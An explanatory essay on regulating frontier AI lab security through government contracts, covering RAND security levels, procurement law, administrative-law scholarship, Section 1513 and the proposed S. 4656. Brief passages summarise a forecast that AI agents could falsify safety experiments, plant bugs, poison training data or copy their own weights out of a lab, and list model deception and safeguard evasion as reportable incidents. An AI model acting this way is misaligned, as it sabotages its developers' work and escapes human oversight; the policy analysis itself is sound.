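# Using government contracts instead of legislation to impose security on frontier AI developers

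## What does it mean to regulate AI labs by contract?

Regulation by contract uses government purchases to make companies follow rules that a statute or an agency regulation could otherwise impose. The government writes the rules into its contracts, and companies that want the business accept them. US agencies have long set cybersecurity standards for their suppliers this way and have begun to do the same with artificial intelligence. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman calls this approach flexible but "profoundly inadequate" because the government negotiates the rules with one vendor at a time.

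The rules at issue are security rules for frontier AI developers, or labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No federal statute sets a security standard for all of them. In the first week of December 2026, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, was still arguing that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Financial Times, quoted in Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). California and the European Union do have AI laws. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal published in June 2026, lists the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident and takes its definition of catastrophic risk from the California statute.

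### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 distinct ways to gain access to the weights. That count comes from a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

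Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. Weights are stored in files, but knowledge of a better training method is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways such knowledge can leak.

Sabotage damages the work done on a model's weights without removing them from the lab. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of 20 experts to forecast how this might happen once AI agents do most of a lab's research. An agent with goals of its own, or an employee directing one, could falsify a safety experiment, plant bugs in code or insert harmful material into training data. The paper also warned that an agent might copy its own software out of the lab.

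Insiders make all of this easier. Anthropic now recommends that once AI can automate AI research, labs should have controls that even "the company's CEO" cannot get around.

Two incidents from 2026 show how ordinary the security gaps at frontier labs can be. In July, the small security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), an essay that argues against racing ahead before the labs are secure. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest, which they could reach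 for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it discovered the breach, and nobody took any weights. Neither incident, however, involved a foreign intelligence service.

### The RAND security levels

The usual scale for rating a lab's defenses comes from a 2024 RAND report. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe the kind of attacker a lab can probably stop. A lab at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL2 adds professional hackers who look for easy targets, SL3 adds organized cybercrime groups and most insiders, and SL4 adds routine operations by the hackers of capable states. SL5 adds attacks by the strongest states when the lab is a top priority for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper that attempts a first detailed standard for that level, describes attackers with state infrastructure and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

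Anthropic has said the most about its security level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections it calls ASL-3, a level on its own scale, not RAND's. It said the security half was meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, keeps ASL-3 as the company's baseline. It recommends something close to SL4 across the industry for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research.

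In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds Anthropic's reply that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating, but it changes little, because Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers with novel attacks. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard of protection.

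The labs have not fixed their security partly because the measures are burdensome and partly because of competition. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and restricting what staff can see. Mehta notes that such steps could slow the development of new models. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if careful developers hold back while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Clymer and colleagues thought that defending against the best-resourced attackers would take years, so a lab that waits for its rivals to start is using up time it may need.

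This is the usual argument for a rule that binds everyone. Congress has not written one, but the government buys a great deal of AI.

### How a purchase carries a rule

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy access to a frontier model and wants the lab to report any theft of its weights within three days. The agency cannot order the lab to do this, but it can take the following steps, most of which Tillipman (2026) describes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*.

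The agency begins with the solicitation, the document that invites offers and sets out what the agency wants, what terms will apply and how it will compare offers. The agency can make the reporting duty a minimum requirement, which excludes any bidder that won't promise to report. Or it can make the duty a discriminator, an optional feature that earns a better rating. A bidder that promises to report then looks less risky and is more likely to win.

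Before signing a contract, the agency checks whether the likely winner is "responsible", which in procurement law means able and fit to do the job. As part of this check, the contracting officer (the official in charge) can review the company's security and operational controls if they are relevant to the work.

Then comes the clause itself, the sentence in the signed contract that creates the duty. The company may also have to certify that it complies. Certification matters because of the False Claims Act, a statute that lets the government recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The falsehood has to be material, meaning that it could have affected the decision to pay. Officials draft with this in mind. When the Department of Energy carried out a 2025 executive order on "woke AI", it told its contracting officers to treat compliance as material to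 award and payment, and warned that a breach could end the contract. (Courts do not take the label as the last word on materiality, but it helps the government's case.)

A flow-down clause requires the contractor to include the same security duty in its subcontracts, and the Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a contractor that has certified its compliance has good reason to impose the duty on its suppliers, because their failure could make its certification false. A lab whose model is built into another company's product can therefore end up with federal security terms in its commercial agreements without ever having signed a government contract.

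If a lab breaks a security promise in its contract, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract, or count the breach against the lab when it next bids. The Justice Department can sue over a false certification. These remedies apply only to labs that made such a promise.

Security requirements in government contracts can come from Congress, the president or a single agency. Congress can order them, as it did in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which calls for a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. A president can issue an executive order, which budget officials and agencies then turn into contract language. An agency can also write a requirement into a single purchase without any general rule requiring it.

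### From discriminator to floor

Tillipman thinks the discriminator often does more than the floor at first, because companies change what they do to win points before anyone has announced a requirement. Her main example is the executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026. Under it, labs may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing system. But an agency can still give credit to bidders that took part, and once most serious bidders take part, it can make participation a requirement.

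Other programs have also used government purchasing to impose security requirements. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, started as guidance from the White House budget office. Cloud companies soon needed it in practice to sell to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cybersecurity, grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract requirement. Industry resistance narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, which shows the limits of this approach.

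### Two kinds of agreement

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard clauses and a set procedure for disputes. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, or OT, which is not governed by the FAR and contains mostly whatever terms the two sides negotiate. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was an OT.

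If the Pentagon's negotiators forget to ask for incident reporting in an other transaction (OT) agreement, or trade it away for speed, no default clause requires it. An OT also lets them ask for protections written specifically for model weights, which the standard procurement clauses were not designed to cover.

### Who binds whom

AI contracts can restrict either the government or the lab. Public argument has mostly been about labs trying to limit what the government does with their models. Anthropic, for example, wanted contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its refusal to give them up led the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on national security grounds. The government may also use contracts to impose security duties on labs, such as guarding model weights, screening staff and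 reporting breaches.

Tillipman considers contracts weak at restraining the government and "highly effective at conscripting the market that supplies them". The government can order changes to a contract or end it for its own convenience. Under a FAR contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money afterward. A lab can walk away, but Tillipman points out that by then the use it objected to has already happened. Where a limit only repeats existing law, as in the terms OpenAI published in early 2026, the Pentagon interprets that law in the moment.

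Most of those features help the government when the direction is reversed. It controls payment, can terminate the contract and decides who gets the next one. It is also the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, a combination no ordinary customer has.

Confidence that AI labs would accept security terms in government contracts rests on analogy. The federal programs FedRAMP and CMMC show that suppliers will accept such terms, though accepting them doesn't guarantee compliance. Many of the cloud vendors and defense contractors in those programs also had few other customers, whereas a lab with a large commercial business can more easily refuse.

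One of four objections to governing AI security by contract is that a lab can drop the government as a customer if the terms are too burdensome, though Tillipman observes that contractors rarely do and prefer to fight over the terms. A second is that a contract binds only the companies that sign it and, through flow-down clauses, some of their suppliers. A lab that sells nothing to the government, directly or indirectly, can leave its weights unprotected, and state hackers can target that lab instead.

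Third, outsiders often cannot read a contract's terms or even learn what kind of agreement it is, which makes its rules hard to criticize or copy. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in 2026, it did not disclose whether the deal was an OT or a FAR contract.

The last objection is that Congress may never hold the debate. Technology executives got the signing ceremony for the June 2026 order canceled because there was one visible text to oppose. Tillipman doubts that anyone could do the same with requirements scattered over thousands of solicitations and clauses. She also sees why the labs welcomed the voluntary scheme, since agreeing to it gives them their best argument against a mandatory one.

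## What have administrative lawyers said about government by contract?

In *Regulation by Contract: The New Prerogative* (1979), the legal scholar Terence Daintith examined how the British government was using its purchasing to hold down wages. The prerogative is the set of powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without a statute. Daintith thought ministers had found another such power in their contracts.

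### Pay limits without a statute

In July 1977 Britain's Labour government published a policy paper on inflation. The government wanted national earnings to grow by no more than 10 percent, but accepted that no single figure could bind every pay negotiation. It said that if a firm's pay settlement clearly went against the policy, it would take this into account in its purchasing. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Conservative spokesman John Nott read these passages to the House of Commons the following February.

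Ministers acted on that paragraph. A firm whose pay settlement exceeded the limit could lose public contracts and other discretionary government help. According to a written answer in Hansard (1978), a firm got off the blacklist by bringing its wages back within the limit, and the bodies that placed public contracts were then told that the sanctions had ended.

For a firm that depended on government work, the threat of losing contracts had much the same force as a law. W. T. Parker, an electrical contractor, told its employees that it would lose over 65 percent of its business if it paid the wage it had agreed with them. Ford, however, settled at 12 percent and suffered no sanction. Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Conservative economic spokesman, compared the two cases in a debate and asked whether Ford had escaped because of its size (Hansard, 1978). He also described High Speed Turnings, a firm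 of 20 or 30 workers, whose owner said he had learned from a journalist that he was on the list of sanctioned firms.

Ministers would not publish the list of blacklisted firms. Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister, said that withholding contracts was a matter "between the Government and the firm concerned" (Hansard, 1977). Three months later, an MP asked him to name 19 blacklisted firms, and he refused.

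Howe complained that the government was punishing firms for an offense that no law defined, without notice, a hearing or an appeal. His account is hostile because he was trying to defeat the government. But the refusals to publish are in the minister's own words, and the historian Alix Green found a similar emphasis in the records of John Lewis, a department store group that the government blacklisted in 1977. According to Green's *'Secret lists and sanctions'* (2019), critics of that decision focused more on its constitutional meaning than on the lost trade.

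The government could answer that it had announced the policy openly, as the MP Enoch Powell reminded Howe during the debate, and that no firm has a right to sell to the state. Announcing the policy only partly answers the charge of secrecy, since a published policy is little use to a firm that cannot tell what counts as a breach or whether officials think it has committed one.

The arrangement did not last. The government had asked local councils to put a pay clause in their contracts, and the clause depended on one section of a 1975 act. When the section lapsed in July 1978, the clause lapsed too, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1978). That December the government lost a Commons vote over sanctions against Ford and abandoned them. (The Carter administration was planning something similar in the United States. In the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Council on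 Wage and Price Stability* (1978), government lawyers advised that the president could make wage and price guidelines a condition of federal contracts.)

### Command and spending

According to Daintith (1982), in *Legal Analysis of Economic Policy*, a government has essentially three resources for changing what companies do: force, wealth and respect. In his example, a government worried about imported televisions could ban or tax them (force), subsidize British manufacturers (wealth), or run a "Buy British" campaign, which relies on people's respect for the government. All three work by making the behavior the government wants more attractive than the alternative. Daintith called the use of force *imperium* (ruling by command) and the use of wealth *dominium* (ruling by spending), terms British lawyers still use.

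The distinction matters because constitutional limits mostly apply to government by command. Ministers need Parliament's approval to create a crime or a tax, but once they have a budget they can attach conditions to spending it with far less scrutiny. Daintith thought lawyers had been slow to notice this because they studied constitutional principles and paid little attention to what governments were doing. He thought the contract power was a serious constitutional problem well before the fight over pay made it famous.

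Daintith's theory weakens the argument that government contracts leave firms free because, unlike laws, they can be turned down. He held that companies make choices under laws too, calculating the likely fine and the chance of being caught, and negotiating with regulators over how much to comply. Refusing a contract term also costs a firm money, and for some firms it costs more than breaking a law. Parker would have lost most of its business, while Ford had much less to lose. So whether a firm truly consents depends on how much of its income comes from the government.

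Two of Daintith's other points are relevant to frontier labs, although he was writing about factories and shops. He observed that a government dealing with a small number of firms can negotiate with each one, learn how it works and ask for precise changes. He also suggested that the more precise a government's goal is, the more it will prefer to reward the behavior it wants over penalizing everything else. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services is a very precise goal. By his reasoning, contracts are an unusually practical way to address this problem, whatever their constitutional faults.

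### Can a contract spread public duties?

American lawyers came to the subject through privatization. By the 1990s, private companies were running prisons, nursing homes and welfare programs for the government, and many scholars feared that this let the state escape its own rules. Jody Freeman, an administrative law professor, argued that privatization could also extend those rules to the companies.

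Freeman's starting point was that regulators already bargain. They negotiate permits and settle lawsuits, and seldom simply give orders. *The Private Role in Public Governance* (Freeman, 2000) described governance as a set of negotiated relationships between public and private actors. So a contract can make private companies behave more like public bodies. For example, a nursing home that wants public money might have to give residents notice and a hearing before moving them, or accept visits from a community oversight committee. *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (Freeman, 2006) called this "publicization", in which companies take on public goals in exchange for lucrative government work.

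Freeman argues in *Contracting State* that agencies can use contracts to do indirectly what they cannot do directly for legal or political reasons, and that companies may agree to requirements that would not otherwise apply to them. The argument applies quite directly to AI security, where an agency can impose a duty to report stolen model weights only as a customer.

The most developed defense of this kind of policy is Christopher McCrudden's *Buying Social Justice* (2007), a study of how governments have used their purchasing to promote equality. McCrudden, a legal scholar, pointed out that the state is both a customer and a regulator, and saw no good reason for it to set aside its public commitments when it buys goods and services. The best-known example is an American executive order of 1965 that required federal contractors to take active steps against job discrimination. President Trump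 revoked it in January 2025. Critics say such policies raise prices, give officials room for favoritism and burden purchasing with goals unrelated to the goods.

That last criticism has less force against a security clause than it had against pay limits. If someone steals the model an agency relies on and studies it for weaknesses, the agency has a worse product, whereas a department store's wage settlement did not affect the goods it sold. But a security clause has less to do with what the agency buys when it covers models that the lab uses only internally.

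Freeman recorded the opposing view, held by many administrative lawyers, that a regulator must have authority over the companies it regulates and gives up that authority when it bargains with them. William Funk, another law professor, argued that negotiated rulemaking, in which agencies draft regulations together with the affected parties, quietly undermines the basic concepts of American administrative law. Companies in such talks typically promise not to challenge the resulting regulation, so courts have fewer chances to review it.

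Her own examples also show how a bargain can limit what the government may demand later. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which lets landowners disturb endangered species if they follow a conservation plan, promised them "no surprises", meaning it would add no burdens if circumstances changed. A lab might well want the same promise about security. But attackers improve every year, and an agency that had agreed to fixed terms would have to pay for each upgrade or wait for the next contract.

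Freeman did not think these objections settled the matter. In 2000 she thought the growth of contracting could increase accountability overall if agencies wrote specific terms, set graduated penalties and hired people to manage the contracts. In *Government by Contract* (2009), a collection she edited with Martha Minow, the contributors wrote about military contractors and other outsourced government work, and much of the debate concerned how to supervise contractors the government was plainly going to keep using.

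### What the public loses

Before a US agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision, and people harmed by the rule can ask a court to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts government contracts from notice and comment. Government-wide purchasing rules go through a separate comment process, but the terms an agency negotiates with one company do not. Aman (2002) listed this loss of public participation and a greater reliance on bargaining among the marks of a new kind of administrative law.

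Courts are not much of a substitute. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring explain in *Transactional Administration* (2018) that a company generally cannot challenge the award of a contract unless it competed for it. Members of the public are in an even weaker position. Freeman suggested fixing this by giving outsiders a right to enforce the contract, so that nursing home residents, for example, could sue when the state failed to supervise the home. It is harder to see who would hold such a right against an AI lab, because nearly everyone has an interest in a dangerous model not being stolen, and courts are reluctant to hear claims that everyone shares equally.

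*Accountability: A Public Law Analysis of Government by Contract* (2001), by the British public lawyer Anne Davies, drew on a study of contracts within the National Health Service. She argued that a contract can improve accountability because it states in advance what each side owes, but only if the purchaser sets clear standards, checks performance and is willing to act on what it finds. She did not think private contract law was enough to ensure this, and wanted public law to supply the missing rules. However, each added procedure takes away some of the speed that made a contract attractive.

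The US Constitution limits what the government may do to people, but it mostly doesn't limit private companies. Gillian Metzger, a constitutional lawyer at Columbia, argued in *Privatization as Delegation* (2003) that the government can therefore avoid those limits by handing its power to a company. Courts usually ask whether officials were substantially involved in the particular act that caused the harm. Metzger objected that this test lets a company with wide discretion over a public program escape scrutiny, while an agency that supervises its contractor closely is more likely to find the Constitution applied to it, which gives agencies a reason to supervise less. She proposed that courts ask whether the government had set up the arrangement so that someone could enforce constitutional limits, by suing the company or in some other way.

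Her theory covers companies that act on the government's behalf, which she admitted are often hard to distinguish from companies that simply sell it something. A lab protecting its own files is not exercising government power, but screening staff is a closer case. A contract might require a lab to investigate its researchers' foreign ties and remove anyone who looks like a risk. A federal employee investigated this way would have constitutional protections, but a researcher at a private lab might have none, even though the government had asked for the investigation.

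### Deals in place of rules

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government rescued banks and insurers through a rapid series of negotiated transactions. Steven Davidoff and David Zaring wrote the standard legal account of these rescues in *Regulation by Deal* (2009). They argued that officials used contracts to avoid some legal constraints, and justified their actions more by hard bargaining than by statutory authority. Dealmakers also tended to move from one transaction to the next without worrying much about consistency. Even so, Davidoff and Zaring thought the government had stretched the law without breaking it.

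Eric Posner, a law professor who introduced Davidoff and Zaring's paper in the Volokh Conspiracy post *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*, disagreed with it. Davidoff and Zaring saw legal constraints, but he and Adrian Vermeule saw "black and gray holes" in the law that the executive branch had exploited. The rescue statute that Congress eventually passed gives him some support. Posner and Vermeule note that the Treasury had asked for about $700 billion and open-ended discretion over how to use it. If they are right, a vote in Congress does not guarantee much control over the executive branch, and a statute that only tells an agency to put security terms in its contracts could leave nearly all the important decisions to negotiators.

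An emergency can excuse a lot, but Davidoff Solomon (the same author under a longer name) and Zaring became more worried when the first Trump administration began making policy through deals in ordinary times, starting with one that gave an air conditioning company local tax breaks for keeping jobs in the United States. They proposed several controls: openness about the terms, a waiting period before the government signs, and equal treatment of companies in the same position. High Speed Turnings lacked that last protection when Ford went unpunished. For AI, equal treatment would mean that two labs with equally dangerous models face the same security demands even if one negotiates better.

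Davidoff Solomon and Zaring also stated the best argument against their own position, which is that people who think rulemaking has become hopelessly slow will see a deal as the cure. Speed matters a lot in AI security, since a regulation can take years to write and a lab may release several generations of models in that time. But a waiting period of a few weeks would add little delay by comparison, so the need for speed is a weak argument against the controls they suggested.

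### The argument reaches AI

Scholars first applied these ideas to the AI that governments use. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that an agency that buys a machine learning system also adopts the policy choices the vendor built into it. A tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, has to strike some balance between detaining harmless people and releasing dangerous ones. Purchasing officials tend to treat the tool as equipment, so nobody in government deliberately makes that choice. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to make such decisions through a reasoned and public process, but agencies buy too much software to hold a public debate over every setting.

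Cary Coglianese, an expert on regulation, was more hopeful about contracts. He and Lavi Ben Dor described purchasing as a way to govern AI in the absence of general legislation. *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), which he wrote with Erik Lampmann, argued that agencies could require vendors to disclose what the public needs to know, so that companies could not later withhold it as a trade secret. Security officials could use the same method to get information about a lab's breaches, provided they ask for it before signing the contract.

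Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law, doubts that government purchasing can substitute for legislation. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit from a public sector procurement perspective*, he argues that buyers need requirements they can specify and check, but goals such as "trustworthy" or "explainable" AI have no agreed measure. Without a legal standard to apply, purchasers may fall back on standards written by the industry, which lets the companies set their own obligations.

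Security is easier to assess than trustworthiness, but only up to a point. An official can check whether a lab requires two people to approve any access to its model weights. It is far harder to judge whether the lab could keep out a powerful state's hackers, as the dispute over the ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

In March 2026, Tillipman applied the older constitutional worry to frontier models, arguing that agreements between the government and individual vendors lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. Her main evidence was OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which was negotiated in a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was rushed. After a backlash from users and AI workers, he announced new limits on domestic surveillance by posting an internal memo on X. Tillipman also noted that the administration was removing many standard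 requirements from the federal purchasing rules, so more depends on each negotiation.

Public pressure did change the contract terms in this episode, but it worked because the subject was surveillance and people had heard about it. A weak clause on reporting security breaches is unlikely to start a boycott.

David Gantt, a Harvard law student, argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026) that private limits on military AI reduce the pressure on Congress to act, because people who feel protected stop demanding protection. He was writing about limits that companies place on the government, but security terms that the government places on companies could have the same effect. His critics say that waiting for this Congress is unrealistic. Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious gap, but this is persuasive only if the contract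 terms provide no real protection.

### Six tests for a contract rule

These arguments supply six tests for judging any attempt to impose security on AI labs by contract:

- Coverage: how many of the companies that create the risk do the terms bind, counting those that sell nothing to the government?
- Real consent: could a company refuse the terms without a loss so large that it has no practical choice?
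- Publicity: can outsiders read the terms and find out how the government applies them to each company?
- Participation: can people who are not signing the contract, such as rival companies, independent experts and the public, comment before the terms take effect?
- Enforceability: can someone detect a breach, and does that person have the power and the incentive to act on it?
- Durability: does the duty survive a new administration, a renegotiation or the end of the contract?

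No contract is likely to do well on all six. If labs can easily refuse, their consent is more genuine but coverage is worse. Publicity also has to be limited, because a full description of a lab's defenses would help attackers. The government can still publish the duties it imposes and whether each lab has met them, which is more than British ministers were willing to tell Parliament about 19 firms.

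## What security duties can be written into a lab's contract?

A contract can require a lab to protect its models, to report security incidents, or both. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to put protective duties into its AI contracts (Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026). Three proposals followed in 2026, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), which includes a duty to report thefts and other incidents. She and Senator Jim Banks later proposed a separate reporting bill for the largest AI contractors. Representative Ronny Jackson drafted an amendment to the House defense bill that would give labs nonbinding security advice.

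### Which AI and which companies Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. He must then amend the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

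The framework applies to any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and to the components used to develop and run it. Under the statute, these include source code, model weights, training data, the software that tests whether a system is trustworthy, and details of its methods and algorithms. The framework covers them wherever the lab keeps them. A lab that runs a copy of its model on a classified military network would therefore also have to protect the weights on its own commercial servers, because a thief could steal the same model from there.

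A model that the Pentagon has not bought falls outside the definition. This is a serious gap, because a lab's most capable model is often one it is still testing. Labs reuse code and training methods from one model to the next, so a thief who breaks into the servers for a new model may also take code and methods that went into the one the Pentagon uses. The definition could be read to cover that shared code, but not the new model's weights.

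The duty falls on any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. "Or other agreement" covers OTs, which are not ordinary federal contracts. The choice to amend the DFARS leaves a gap because those rules don't automatically govern OTs. The phrase "other similar action" lets the Pentagon close that gap, for example by instructing its negotiators to include the framework in every AI agreement.

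Security duties are harder to impose on a lab when the Pentagon gets the lab's model through a reseller, such as a cloud company, because the reseller has signed the agreement and the lab may not have. Section 1513 contains no flow-down requirement, so the Pentagon would have to write one into the rules.

### What the framework must contain

Section 1513 requires the framework to address risks including theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering by adversaries, counterfeit parts, and poisoned training data, which is data that someone has altered to corrupt the resulting model. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring, and procedures for reporting incidents. The section doesn't set a deadline for incident reports or specify who should receive them.

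The item on insiders refers only to risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which leaves out the lab's own researchers and contractors, even though they are the people with access to the weights. The Pentagon could still cover them, because the list is a minimum and the framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security, but Congress did not explicitly require it to.

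The Pentagon must build on existing standards as far as it can. The statute points to the 800 series of security guides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies already use, and to CMMC. The law firm Crowell & Moring described the result as a possible "CMMC for AI" in a January 2026 client alert.

Reusing CMMC saves time because contractors and assessors already know it, but it was designed for a different problem. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that CMMC applies to contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data, mostly information that belongs to the government or that a company produces for it. Model weights belong to the lab, which made them with its own money for both commercial and military customers. They are valuable to thieves even if the lab holds no Pentagon data. An AI version of CMMC would have to protect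 the supplier's own product, including from the supplier's staff.

For the most capable systems, Section 1513 goes much further than ordinary contractor security. The framework must prioritize the systems of greatest interest to hackers, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command and comparable work. Agencies build those systems to withstand foreign intelligence services, so the strictest tier would probably mean SL4 or higher on RAND's scale. Outside reviews have placed OpenAI and Anthropic below that level.

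The statute softens this in two ways. Any extra requirements for highly capable AI should, where feasible, be general enough to suit all of the Pentagon's software, with AI-specific parts where needed. The contract rules must also be narrowly tailored to what each company does. It is sensible for a cloud company that only stores a model to face different demands from the lab that trained it, but storage still needs careful protection because someone who wants to steal the weights will go wherever they are stored.

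### How the Pentagon must weigh costs

Congress also requires the Secretary, when he writes the contract rules, to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of reducing security risks. He must also consider the effect on America's technological leadership and, where feasible, make clear to officials what they give up by choosing one requirement over another.

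*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, compares this instruction with a strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. The memo declared that "speed wins" and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold expect the Pentagon to favor speed, and think Congress may have to be persistent to get a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

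The statute gives Hegseth less freedom than his memo might suggest. He must weigh costs when he writes the contract rules, but the requirement for a tier comparable to national security systems comes earlier, in the instructions for the framework, which simply say that the Secretary "shall ensure" it. He could shrink that tier by deciding that very few systems are capable enough to belong in it, but leaving it out would be much harder to justify.

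The drawbacks of security terms deserve weighing, and not only for the industry's sake. If the terms delay a lab's best model by a year, soldiers will use an older one, or the lab will decide that working with the Pentagon is not worth the trouble. Strict terms could also favor the largest companies, which can spread the cost of secure facilities over more customers. But the benefits are difficult to include in the same analysis, because a theft harms the whole country, while the Pentagon's analysts will naturally notice the delays that its own program managers complain about.

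### Deadlines, and what has happened since

The only deadline in Section 1513 required the Pentagon to update the congressional defense committees on its progress by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the law's enactment. The section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The framework must include a plan with timelines and milestones, so the Pentagon sets the schedule against which Congress will judge it.

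Congress was stricter elsewhere in the same act. Section 1533 sets a June 2027 deadline for a standard framework to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, and a January 2028 deadline for assessing major systems. Basumallik and colleagues worry that even this schedule is slow, since labs release new frontier models many times a year.

CMMC is a discouraging precedent because it took so long to finalize. Crowell & Moring trace it to a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, but the Pentagon didn't finalize it until autumn 2025, and the firm notes that many contractors were unprepared even then. At a similar pace, AI security terms would become binding in the early 2030s. The AI framework might move faster by borrowing from CMMC, but CMMC offers the least help with the hardest parts, such as protecting model weights from insiders.

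If the Pentagon met its deadline, Congress received the June update, but the statute does not require anyone to publish it. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming. They advised outside experts to watch for requests for information, because the Pentagon must consult industry and academia while it develops the framework. That consultation partly makes up for the lack of public comment on individual contracts, though labs usually hear about invitations to industry before their critics do.

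On June 5 the president ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing procedures within 120 days, by early October, so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Officials had no deadline for finishing the security rules for those purchases.

Crowell & Moring expected the framework to shape security practice well beyond defense because the Pentagon buys so much. That could happen, but Section 1513 does not oblige any lab to do anything until the Pentagon writes the framework and puts it into agreements.

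Lawfare notes that Section 6601 of the same defense act also tasks the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) with developing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. This guidance would address the threats frontier labs face much more directly than anything in CMMC. It would not be binding on its own, but the Pentagon could use it to set the requirements for the strictest tier.

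### What S. 4656 would make labs report

Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on June 2, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Most of the bill concerns how the Pentagon may use AI, with limits on nuclear targeting, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One section would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its frontier AI agreements with contractors, and it specifies what the clause must cover.

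According to the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a lab would have 72 hours from discovery to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including a model's own attempts to copy weights out, and credible evidence of attempts or serious weaknesses;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems, including through insiders;
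- a compromise of the lab's software, hardware, cloud or data suppliers that could affect what the Pentagon receives;
- poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data, safety filters, monitoring systems or evaluation pipelines.

The lab would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability, a failure of access controls, or worrying behavior by a model. Such behavior includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action, and a material increase in the ability to hack or to automate AI research. The Secretary could add other incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting them.

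The data-labeling breach at Anthropic involved no stolen weights and no foreign government, so most of the 72-hour items would not apply. But a flaw had let people misuse a model, and the bill lists access-control failures that could permit misuse. Anthropic would probably have had seven days after discovering the breach to report it.

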